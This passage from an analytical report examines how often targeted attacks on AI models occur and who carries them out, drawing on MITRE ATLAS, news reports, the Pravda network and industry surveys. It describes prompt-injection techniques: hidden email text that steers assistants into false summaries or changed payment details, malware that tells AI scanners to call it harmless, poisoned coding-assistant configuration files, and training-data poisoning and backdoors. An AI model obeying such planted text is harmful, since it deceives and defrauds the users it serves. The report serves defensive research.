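| Gmail mailings | Yes, to let the attackers' mail through | In part, their own later mail | No | Broad, with a chosen outcome |
| Tay | Nothing specific | No | No | Broad |

The identity fraud is hard to classify as targeted or indiscriminate. Each false claim harms one named person, but a thief with a long list of stolen names doesn't care which of them work. Barreno and colleagues would have put such a campaign towards the indiscriminate end of their axis, like the spammer who needs any one of dozens of adverts to get through. No case in the table matches the contractor who hides a single rival's bid.

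### Exercises and incidents in MITRE ATLAS

Researchers learn of many of these cases through ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems started by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS had 13 case studies at its launch (MITRE, 2021) and 33 in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, a training company, put the number at 57 in August 2026 and called all of them "real-world".

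That description is misleading because MITRE labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise. In an exercise, researchers attack a system to show that it can be done. For example, researchers have fooled malware detectors made by Palo Alto Networks and Cylance, and an email filter made by Proofpoint. Vassilev and colleagues note that these demonstrations didn't lead to attacks in the wild.

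MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. One incident is enough for the highest grade, so the grade doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique. A realized technique may also be only preparation for an attack, such as collecting publicly available models and data.

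MITRE's *ATLAS* (July 2026 edition) labels 5 of the 13 case studies numbered CS0042 to CS0054 as incidents and 8 as exercises. The split may differ in the rest of the catalogue, since these 13 are consecutive entries rather than a random sample. The five incidents also vary in how much they involve attacking a model.

| Incident | What happened | Did it try to mislead or control the victim's model? |
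|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Malicious software received its orders through an OpenAI service | No, it used the service as a communication channel |
| LAMEHUG | Malicious software had a language model write its commands | No, the attackers used AI as a tool |
| Skynet | Malicious software carried text directing AI scanners to report that it was harmless | Yes, but it didn't work on the models that researchers tried |
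| Amazon Q | An intruder added instructions to a coding assistant's software that would have made an agent delete users' files | Yes, but a coding error stopped it from running |
| Postmark | A fake add-on for AI agents secretly copied users' emails to its maker | No, the add-on itself was dishonest |

Two of the five were attempts to control a model, and neither is known to have succeeded. Skynet most resembles the evasion attacks above, although its author was trying to fool language models rather than an ordinary malware classifier.

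ATLAS also includes a case similar to the clerk's false account number. A planted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot give fraudulent bank details to a user who asked about one particular company. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, carried out the attack, so the case shows that such an attack can work but does not count as a real one.

Whether an attack counts as an exercise or an incident depends on who carried it out and why, and either can affect real people. In one exercise, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for the assistant ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw, and sixteen users ran it within eight hours. The add-on only warned them, but a criminal could have used the same weakness to take over their computers.

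### What the databases leave out

When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" produced 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" produced 6. Such attacks were evidently a small part of the database, but the search would have missed any report that described one only in everyday language, such as a news story about a man in a red wig.

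The same case can also appear in several sources without independent confirmation. The VirusTotal case is in ATLAS, AVID and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, but AVID classifies its entry as an ATLAS case study, and Vassilev and colleagues cite ATLAS. All three rely on one set of observations, made by McAfee.

A more serious difficulty is that a case enters the record only if someone notices the attack and then chooses to publish it. If N is the number of attacks of some kind, the expected number on record is

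N × P(noticed) × P(published, if noticed).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 targeted attacks and 100 broad ones. Defenders notice 2% of the targeted attacks and 80% of the broad ones, and publish a quarter of those they notice. The record will contain 5 targeted attacks and 20 broad ones. Someone who counted the recorded cases would conclude that broad attacks were four times as common as targeted ones, when they were a tenth as common.

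Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the record can't simply be corrected. The example also doesn't show that there are many hidden targeted attacks, since the list of cases would be just as short if hardly anyone was trying. Companies may tell a confidential survey about attacks they haven't made public, but they can't report attacks they never noticed.

Organizations also have different incentives to publish. Security companies such as McAfee gain customers by describing attacks they have found. ID.me had reason to advertise how much fraud it was catching. A bank that reported tampering with its loan model would gain little and would face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit.

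The most precise attacks may go unreported because the victims don't notice them. If an attacker poisons an email filter to hide a rival's bid, the buyer never sees the bid, and the rival assumes that someone else offered a better price.

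## Who has been identified behind targeted attacks

The attackers most firmly identified behind targeted attacks on AI models are job applicants, academics, security researchers and companies promoting themselves. Criminals also attack models, but mostly anonymously or under an alias. State-linked groups use AI heavily to attack people and computers, but the evidence that they try to mislead other people's models is limited and disputed.

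| Attacker | What they want | What access they have | How firmly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| People seeking a decision about themselves | A job, a good review or a court ruling | The document they submit | Usually by name, because the document carries it |
| Companies | Recommendations from AI assistants | Their own web pages and links | By name, as with the 31 that Microsoft found |
| Criminals | Money and passwords | Email, false applications and software that developers download | One convicted fraudster, one group with an alias, and many unknown phishers |
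| State-linked groups | Influence and secrets | The public web, and whatever they can hack | Often traced to a country, but their intentions towards models are uncertain |
| Activists and artists | To deter or damage AI developers | Pages and pictures that they publish | Mostly anonymous, though some announce their purpose |
| Insiders | Money, revenge or a political goal | Training data and sometimes weights | No confirmed case among those described here |
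| Security researchers | To expose a weakness | Test accounts and published tools | By name, in their own reports |

Applicants and companies are easy to identify because the planted text promotes them, which is good evidence but not proof that they planted it. A resume-writing service could hide text in a resume without telling the applicant, and a web designer could install a promotional button without telling the company what it does. A false bank account number also points to whoever benefits, but a competent criminal won't use an account in their own name. Identified attackers are therefore disproportionately people who had little reason to hide.

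### Attackers who use AI and attackers who target it

Many reports about hackers and AI describe people who use a model as a tool rather than attack the victim's models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) covers the two activities separately. The part on AI as a tool is much longer, and all the state-linked groups in the report appear there.

The North Korean group APT45 sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Another attacker tried to learn the exact make and model of a particular person's computer by asking an AI model to find photos of that person using it. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a Chinese group that used Gemini to collect information on people in Pakistan. It also describes an Iranian group that wrote phishing emails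 based on its targets' biographies.

In these operations, the attackers used a model to try to deceive people or break into computers. The operations were targeted in the everyday sense, because the attackers chose their victims, but the model was not the target. Counting them as targeted attacks on AI would greatly inflate the number attributed to states.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reports that attackers hadn't found a breakthrough way around the core security of the leading AI models. Instead, they attacked the software around the models, such as connectors and add-ons. In February 2026, for instance, researchers reported fake add-ons for the assistant OpenClaw that ran hidden code on the user's computer. GTIG calls this method opportunistic because it affects whoever installs the add-on.

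Some attackers try to steal AI models or research, which doesn't require making a model give wrong answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) summarises Google's September report, which describes a Chinese espionage group that sought unpublished AI research from academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Extortionists also stole companies' models and prompts and threatened to publish them. Others try to copy a model by training a new one on its answers, a method called distillation. According to @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, one such operation against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts.

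Google's reports draw on misuse of Gemini, break-ins that the company's staff investigated and its own research, so they can't rule out that states are attacking models that other people run. Google can see a hacker asking Gemini for help with a phishing email, but it may never see a hidden instruction that the same hacker sends to a user of another company's assistant.

### Phishing emails written for two readers

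On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign with one lure for the recipient and another for the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation.

The email contained a password-protected attachment to lure the person and hidden text to manipulate the assistant. The attachment's password was in the message. Security software has trouble inspecting a locked file, and opening this one would lead to stolen passwords or malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the email and later asked for a summary of the inbox, the hidden text could make the assistant present the email as genuine or urgent. The attacker therefore gets a second chance to deceive the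 same person by adding a few lines of text.

Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding such text: comments in the email's code, styling that makes words invisible, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and characters with no width. It recommended removing hidden material before an AI assistant reads the email, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details.

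Another of Barracuda's examples closely resembles the clerk's false account number. An invoice email contained a hidden block that told the assistant to add a false "priority action" changing a supplier's payment details. Infosecurity Magazine lists it among Barracuda's real-world examples but names no sender, recipient or payment, so it shows at most that someone sent such an email.

It isn't clear whether the attackers in the main campaign chose their victims. The sample email listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient. This makes an email look internal, but it is also common in mass mailings, which blind-copy the real recipients. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it described the effect on assistants only as a possibility. Barracuda also has a commercial interest in the threat, since *Threat Spotlight* (2025) advertises the company's products as protection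 against prompt injection.

Researchers had demonstrated a similar trick 15 months earlier. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) describes an email with white, zero-size text that made Gemini's summary include a false security alert and a phone number for fake technical support. A Google spokesman and an analyst at the research company Gartner said at the time that they hadn't seen active attacks using such tactics.

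Other phishers try to mislead the filter that decides whether an email is dangerous. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. It contained hidden instructions for any language model to classify the email as benign, along with a finished risk assessment for the model to repeat. The attachment used an older technique, exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, so it could work only on computers without the patch.

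Many phishers add harmless text that only software will read, instead of instructions. In May 2026, an analyst at Sublime Security told IT Brew that he had found a few dozen distinct cases in one week, including an email that concealed an entire romance novel, but that he hadn't seen the method work (*Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*). OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) gives a much larger figure from Barracuda, but the two are compatible because a phisher can send one email to thousands of people. These phishers don't need to reach any particular recipient, so the emails are a broad attack with a chosen outcome.

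### Attacks through developers' coding assistants

A coding assistant is an agent that reads a programmer's files, writes code and runs commands, so an attacker who controls one of those files may be able to control which commands it runs. An attacker can get a file onto many programmers' computers by tampering with a component that other people's software downloads, which is called a supply-chain attack.

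The best-documented group to do this calls itself TeamPCP, and Google tracks it as UNC6780. In late March 2026, it claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects on GitHub, including LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP stole passwords and access keys from the affected computers and made money from them by partnering with extortion groups. Although LiteLLM is AI software, this part of the campaign was ordinary hacking, because it didn't involve misleading a model.

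The group does try to mislead models with its malicious program Dustmaker. @IT explains that the program hides configuration files in the project folders that coding assistants use. When an assistant reads these files, it runs the attacker's commands without the programmer having to open anything suspicious. The folders already contain many files that programmers seldom inspect, which helps the malicious ones go unnoticed.

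Dustmaker's developers also tried to stop language models from examining its code. Some companies use a model to scan new code for malicious behaviour. The developers put extreme text in the code's comments, apparently to trigger the model's safety features and make it refuse to continue the analysis. The Skynet malware described earlier instead contained instructions for the scanner to report it as harmless. Dustmaker's method needs only a refusal, though a company could defeat it by treating every refusal as an alarm.

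*AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes a break-in that also involved a coding assistant. An attacker took over an active assistant session on a programmer's computer at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and the programmer's computer installed it. The attacker then stole access keys and spread a self-copying program, Shai-Hulud, through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. Later, the attacker poisoned a package published under the company's name, and another employee downloaded it.

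The account does not establish whether the attacker caused the assistant to recommend the package or poisoned a package it would have suggested anyway. Only the first case would be an attack on the model as well as the software. Either way, the programmer had some reason to trust the suggestion because it came from a tool they used every day.

TeamPCP's involvement in the March attacks is fairly well established, since it claimed them and Mandiant investigated many related incidents. But "TeamPCP" is an alias that doesn't identify any person or country. Malware is also becoming weaker evidence of who carried out an attack. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, TeamPCP developed Shai-Hulud, but anyone can now download it. Finding it on a company's computers doesn't show that TeamPCP put it there, and Mandiant doesn't name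 the attacker in its case.

News coverage can also make an attribution look firmer than it is. Google's September report mentions criminals who used an AI chatbot to plan and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. SecurityWeek attributes the theft to TeamPCP, while Infosecurity Magazine attributes it only to a financially motivated attacker. SecurityWeek may be right, but someone who read only its article would have no reason to doubt the name.

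These attackers want a specific outcome, usually the theft of access keys, but most will take keys from anyone who installs the software. The package published under the software company's name had a narrower range of likely victims, mostly that company's staff and customers.

### The Pravda network

The best-known accusation of a state-linked attack on chatbots concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material (it has no connection with the newspaper of that name). Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its size at about 150 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is

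3,600,000 / (150 × 366) ≈ 66 articles per site per day.

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network was publishing for AI models rather than people. It called this "LLM grooming", an attempt to fill the web with text that language models will learn from or look up. In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

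#### Whether the network meant to influence chatbots

The evidence of intent is circumstantial. The network produces no original content, and The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few readers seems strange, and an attempt to influence AI models would explain it. But the operators might also want to raise the ranking of pro-Kremlin stories in search engines, or to impress the officials who fund them with the number of articles.

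Researchers differ in how strongly they accuse the network of trying to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Members of the American Sunlight Project write of a "potential intent" to do so in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard says, in a passage quoted by Meduza (2025), that the network does so deliberately. The evidence in these accounts supports the more cautious wording, because none of them cites an internal document or a statement from the operators that would settle the question.

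#### Whether the network succeeded

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect than NewsGuard. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from two cities, with four repetitions in each, for a total of

13 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Just four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others that cited the network warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, though a third presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

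The result probably differs from NewsGuard's largely because the two teams chose different questions and counted the answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts, didn't publish them all, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. But their own sample of 416 answers is effectively smaller, because three of the four chatbots answered a repeated prompt nearly the same way each time. The sample mostly shows how the chatbots responded to 13 questions on one day in April 2025.

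Individual chatbots also differed widely from the average. Almost all of the 34 citations of Pravda came from Copilot, so about three in ten of its 104 answers probably cited the network. Most of the answers that supported false claims came from Gemini.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable publications hardly cover. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that the researchers either took from NewsGuard or wrote to match specific Pravda stories, and none in response to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers see little support for grooming as the explanation, arguing that successful grooming would have affected answers to all kinds of questions.

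This argument isn't a convincing test of grooming. In the experiments on poisoned training data, the attacker's text had the most effect where it competed with little genuine text. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would therefore succeed first on obscure subjects, which is the pattern the researchers found. They acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose, and Lawfare argues that chatbots are affected by both accidental gaps and deliberate manipulation. The study is better evidence that the effect was small in early 2025 than that nobody was trying to produce it.

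When a chatbot cites a Pravda article, that suggests it found the page through a web search while answering. The citation doesn't show that Pravda's articles changed the model during training, although some accounts of the network say they did. Testing that would require asking the same questions with web search turned off and comparing models trained with and without the articles.

If the network meant to influence chatbots, it chose which false claims they should repeat but not which users would ask about them. Its articles cover so many subjects that the attack would be closer to broad than targeted. A campaign to change chatbots' answers about one local election would fit the definition of a targeted attack much better, and would probably need far fewer than 3.6 million articles.

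### Poison Fountain and deliberate sabotage

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is openly a broad attack, meant to damage AI models in general. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to corrupted data. They hope the models will get worse if enough of that data gets into training sets. They also encourage people to store and spread the data, and Red Hot Cyber reports that they keep a second copy on the Tor anonymity network. They regard regulation as ineffective and see sabotage as the alternative.

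Poison Fountain draws on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can poison a model. But the 250-document backdoor affected only the model's response to one phrase. Making a model worse at everything, as Poison Fountain aims to do, should take far more malicious data, and developers' quality filters may remove data that is badly corrupted.

A broad campaign like this can recruit publicly because its organisers want as many participants as possible and lose little if AI companies know about it. Someone who wanted a model to give false answers about one company would lose the advantage of secrecy by announcing the attack.

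The organisers are anonymous. A single source told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies, and Futurism repeats the claim. If that's true, they want to harm their own employers, but the method they promote doesn't use their inside access, since anyone with a website can add the links. Artists who use Nightshade on their pictures also act as outsiders.

### Why DeepSeek's insecure code doesn't identify an attacker

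In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This resembles a backdoor, with the sensitive subject as the trigger. It also matches a researcher's fear, reported in Fortune (2025), that someone could train a model to be less helpful to certain groups, which it would recognise by their language or interests.

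The finding does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. A developer that trains a model to avoid certain subjects may unintentionally make it worse at any task that mentions them. Unusual details in a prompt can also distract a model, or resemble training text that contained poorer code. The cause could also be a deliberate backdoor, or poisoning by someone outside the company.

The usual rule for updating on evidence shows why the pattern alone can't settle the matter:

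odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding, if planted) / P(finding, if not planted).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a planted backdoor were 1 to 20 before the test, and that the finding is twice as likely if someone planted one than if no one did. The odds then rise to 1 to 10, so an accident is still much more likely. If training the model to avoid political subjects would produce the same pattern as reliably as a backdoor would, the odds don't change.

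Researchers could add equally unusual but harmless details to the prompts to see whether only political details cause mistakes or any distraction does. They could also look at the kinds of mistakes the model makes. An attacker who wanted to break into the resulting software would benefit most from the same exploitable flaw each time, whereas a model that had simply become worse at the task would make a variety of ordinary mistakes. To identify who had planted a recurring flaw, an investigator would also need the training data and a record of who had changed it.

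### Feared attacks by states and insiders

It is reasonable to fear that a state might plant a backdoor in a model, although the evidence here doesn't confirm that one has. A government doesn't need to profit from an attack, and it may be able to pressure a developer within its borders. But the state groups in Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report used models for research, hacking and propaganda, and the report doesn't describe any of them planting a backdoor in one. The Pravda case involves open publication on the web, which is very different from secret access to a model's training.

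An insider could avoid most of the difficulties outsiders face. An employee who prepares training data doesn't have to get a comment past a spam filter or guess which pages a crawler will save, and one with access to the weights could change them directly. None of the attacks described here has been traced to an insider. If an insider did tamper with a model, outside observers who noticed the resulting behaviour would face the same uncertainty as with DeepSeek.

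## What surveys of organisations say about frequency

Confidential surveys can uncover attacks that companies never made public, but they have not yet produced a usable rate for targeted attacks. In the most informative survey, 24 of 139 people said that someone had got around their AI systems, and only 5 of those 24 described an attack on a model. Surveys generally measure rare events badly because a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real cases.

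### Twenty-four reports and five attacks on models

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. They recruited unpaid participants, first through their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities for practitioners. Most respondents worked for organisations in the US or Europe, and the largest groups were in healthcare and IT security.

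The key question was "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17%) answered yes, and 8 of those 24 had seen more than four cases. The researchers then asked for a description of the most severe case.

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on a model, or something that looked like one | 5 |
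| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as hijacking the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third involved job seekers who spammed a system to improve their search, which may resemble the hidden text in resumes. The fourth was a vague report of models retrained to give false outputs.

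The fifth respondent reported that employees at a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is closer to an insider attack than any case in the previous section, although it rests on one anonymous account. It also sounds like a broad attack, since the employees apparently wanted the model to do badly in general rather than give a particular wrong answer.

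Five out of 139 is 3.6%. Leaving out the two vehicle cases gives 2.2%, while counting all nine unclassifiable replies as attacks on models gives 10%. The sample wasn't random, but if it had been, five cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to fill it in because they knew too little, hadn't come across the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field. Their absence probably makes the rate too high. But about 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, and Grosse and colleagues think this may have made attacks look rarer than they are.

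None of these percentages is an annual rate. The question had no time limit, and two colleagues could have reported the same event.

### What practitioners fear

Before naming any attacks, the researchers asked respondents about their most pressing security challenges. Respondents mentioned attacks on models 21 times, ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, and worries about data 52 times. About 17% rated their risk of an attack in the next 12 months high or very high, and half rated it low or very low.

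Respondents then read short descriptions of several attacks and rated how relevant each was to their work. The researchers had made up one of the attacks, in which altered training data would delete an untrained model. It got an average rating of 0.26 on their numerical scale, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for the real attacks. Most respondents evidently noticed that something was wrong with it, but some still reported high concern.

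These ratings are also the closest the survey comes to separating targeted attacks from broad ones. The attacks it described included altering training data to harm the model's performance (availability poisoning) and altering it so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears (a backdoor). The average rating was 2.37 for availability poisoning and 1.76 for backdoors, but both scored 3.0 among the 15 respondents from IT security companies.

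The gap may not mean much. Every respondent saw the description of availability poisoning first, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that people gave lower ratings later because they were getting tired. The ratings also measure concern rather than experience, and the question about experience did not distinguish targeted from broad attacks.

### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) instead asked which parts of an AI system an outsider can reach. They recruited 271 practitioners through social media and online communities between April and July 2023, again without paying them. Only 201 answered every question. The table gives the share of all 271 who chose each answer, and the rest gave another answer or none.

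| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7% | 72% |
| The model's weights | 8% | 76% |
| Sending queries to the model | 40% | 48% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49% | 37% |

A white-box attacker needs both the weights and a way to submit inputs, and only 4% of respondents allowed outsiders both. About 35% allowed what a black-box attacker needs. Many of those limited queries, so an evasion attack that takes just under 100 queries would be possible against between 29% and 44% of the systems. The range is wide because the answer "fewer than 100" could mean 5 or 95. A limit of 100 would have stopped some of the impersonation attacks on Face++, but not the dodging attacks that succeeded almost immediately. The 2023 survey doesn't show how much such limits hinder targeted attacks in general, because the researchers did not distinguish targeted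 from untargeted evasion when they compared query numbers.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the respondents' training data with what researchers assume in poisoning experiments. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, the attacker altered 10–30% of the data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Few respondents took 10–30% of their data from public sources, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that these experiments overestimate how much data an attacker can alter.

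This criticism applies much better to broad poisoning than to targeted poisoning, which can succeed with far less than 1% of the data. Keeping the training data closed doesn't rule out poisoning either. At least 42% of the respondents who did so had taken some of the data from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before they collected it. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so they could have inherited a backdoor without any poison in their own data.

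The 2023 questionnaire asked respondents about attacks they had experienced, but the paper gives no rate. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many of them stemmed from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. Like the incident records discussed earlier, the database can't show how common such incidents are.

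The 2022 and 2023 surveys both predate the widespread use of agents, and the researchers didn't send the second questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The surveys' questions about access also fit agents poorly. For example, a company may prevent outsiders from querying its email assistant, but anyone who knows an employee's address can still send text that the assistant will process.

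### A 2026 comparison of industry and academia

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals and tested training exercises on students. Only 12 professionals took part in the survey. The researchers chose them from 24 volunteers and paid them $5 each. They recruited the volunteers through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni message board. Although the paper is dated 2026, at least some of the answers probably come from before agents were common.

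Professionals with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the researchers ran six tests on the same 12 people, and only one result, for privacy, remains significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

The survey also shows that people's concern depends little on experience. Of the eight participants who had worked with neural networks, four saw security problems in generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, but only one had used them.

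Twelve people are too few to estimate how often attacks happen. Even if they were a random sample and none had ever seen an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

### When false reports outnumber real ones

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes a different problem with larger surveys. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases could be invented. The possible share of invented cases grows as the crime gets rarer.

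For example, suppose that 0.2% of companies have had a targeted attack on a model, and that 1% of the others report one by mistake, perhaps because they misunderstood the question. A survey of 1,000 companies would then get about

1,000 × 0.002 = 2 true reports, and

998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones.

The survey would give a rate of 1.2%, six times the true figure, and five out of six reports would be false. If there had been no attacks, there would still be about 10 reports instead of 12. That difference is smaller than the random variation between samples, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the attacks exist.

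A larger survey would reduce the random variation, but the number of false reports would grow in proportion to the survey's size. To correct for them, researchers would need to know the rate of false reports very precisely. Asking respondents to describe the attack helps a great deal, and in the 2022 survey it cut the 24 reports to 5. Researchers could also ask whether respondents had *experienced* a made-up attack, which would show how many people report things that can't have happened.

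Differences in who responds can distort the result just as badly. If victims are five times as likely as others to respond, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is. Florêncio and Herley think this happened in a 2007 survey of phishing by Gartner, a commercial research company. The survey's victim rate was about ten times as high as three estimates that didn't rely on surveys.

Estimates of losses are even less reliable. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two of almost 5,000 answers because they didn't describe identity theft or were inconsistent. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and tripled it. Losses from targeted attacks would probably be concentrated among even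 fewer victims if, as Herley argued in 2010, the attackers choose victims who are worth the effort.

The source of a survey also matters. Florêncio and Herley cite a warning that security vendors and law enforcement agencies collect many of the available statistics and have an interest in making the problem look larger or smaller.

The term "AI attack" is another source of false reports. A manager might use it for a poisoned model, a stolen chatbot account or a phone call in a cloned voice, but only the first is an attack on a model. If a survey counted all three together, a rise in fraudulent phone calls would look like a rise in attacks on AI. The wording of the question therefore matters more to a headline figure on "AI attacks" than the number of companies surveyed.

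### When a survey finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to treat an absence of reports as an absence of attacks. Suppose investigators check 1,000 randomly chosen systems and find no attacks. If the checks never miss an attack, and a share q of all systems has been attacked, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)^1,000. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%, so the investigators can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. If they check n systems and find no attacks, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

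Now suppose that each check has only a one in ten chance of detecting an attack. The investigators then find an attack in a share 0.1q of systems, and it is this smaller share that they can limit to 0.3%. The upper bound on q is therefore about 3%, or up to 30 attacked systems in a sample where they found none. If s is the share of attacks that the checks detect, the general formula is

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × s).

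| Share of attacks that the checks detect | Upper bound after finding none in 1,000 systems |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.6% |
| One in ten | 3% |
| One in fifty | 15% |
| One in a thousand | No useful limit |

These bounds are the highest rates that the evidence can't rule out, so a bound of 3% doesn't mean that 3% is likely. The calculation also assumes that the checks are equally likely to detect every attack. But they might catch nearly all the crude attacks and none of the careful ones, in which case investigators would learn nothing about how common careful attacks are, however many systems they examined.

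The value of s is the main unknown. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues tried to estimate it by asking practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50 in a pattern that looked uninformative, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The value may be close to one for a broad attack that ruins a model's accuracy, but it could be close to zero for an attack that changes a single prediction, because ordinary accuracy tests will usually miss such a small change.

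### Whether most applications need robust models

Companies have to decide how much to spend on defence without knowing how often attacks happen. One option is a robust model, which is trained to withstand altered inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real-world applications have no immediate need for one. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

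The argument rests on a simple comparison. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others, and that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is then worth having only if

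z < p × A.

For a model with 95% accuracy, and with attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, its accuracy must be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the original model's. A defence that lowers accuracy by 20 points would be worth using only if more than a fifth of all inputs were attacks.

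Raff and colleagues add that companies can often reduce the risk by changing the system around the model. For example, a cryptographic signature on the training data lets a company check whether anyone has altered the files since they were signed. It wouldn't help against data poisoned before signing, such as an altered web page that the company had unknowingly collected.

The weak point in the comparison is the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A borrower who gets a loan through an ordinary error may repay it, or a court can make them, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives

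z < r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

The table applies this to an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
| 0.01% | The same | 0.0095 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 47.5 points |

Targeted attacks tend to be rare and damaging, so they belong towards the bottom of the table. They do more damage than ordinary mistakes because the attacker chooses an input that matters, whereas a mistake affects any input that confuses the model. A filter that accidentally hides one email in 10,000 will mostly hide unimportant ones, but the contractor in the first section makes it hide a rival's bid.

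Raff and colleagues are probably right about most predictive models, such as a shop's sales forecasting model that no outsider can query. They make an exception for unusually damaging errors, and they accept that fraud models, which face potentially hostile customers, are more likely targets. But their formula requires an estimate of p, and the surveys can't provide one for targeted attacks.

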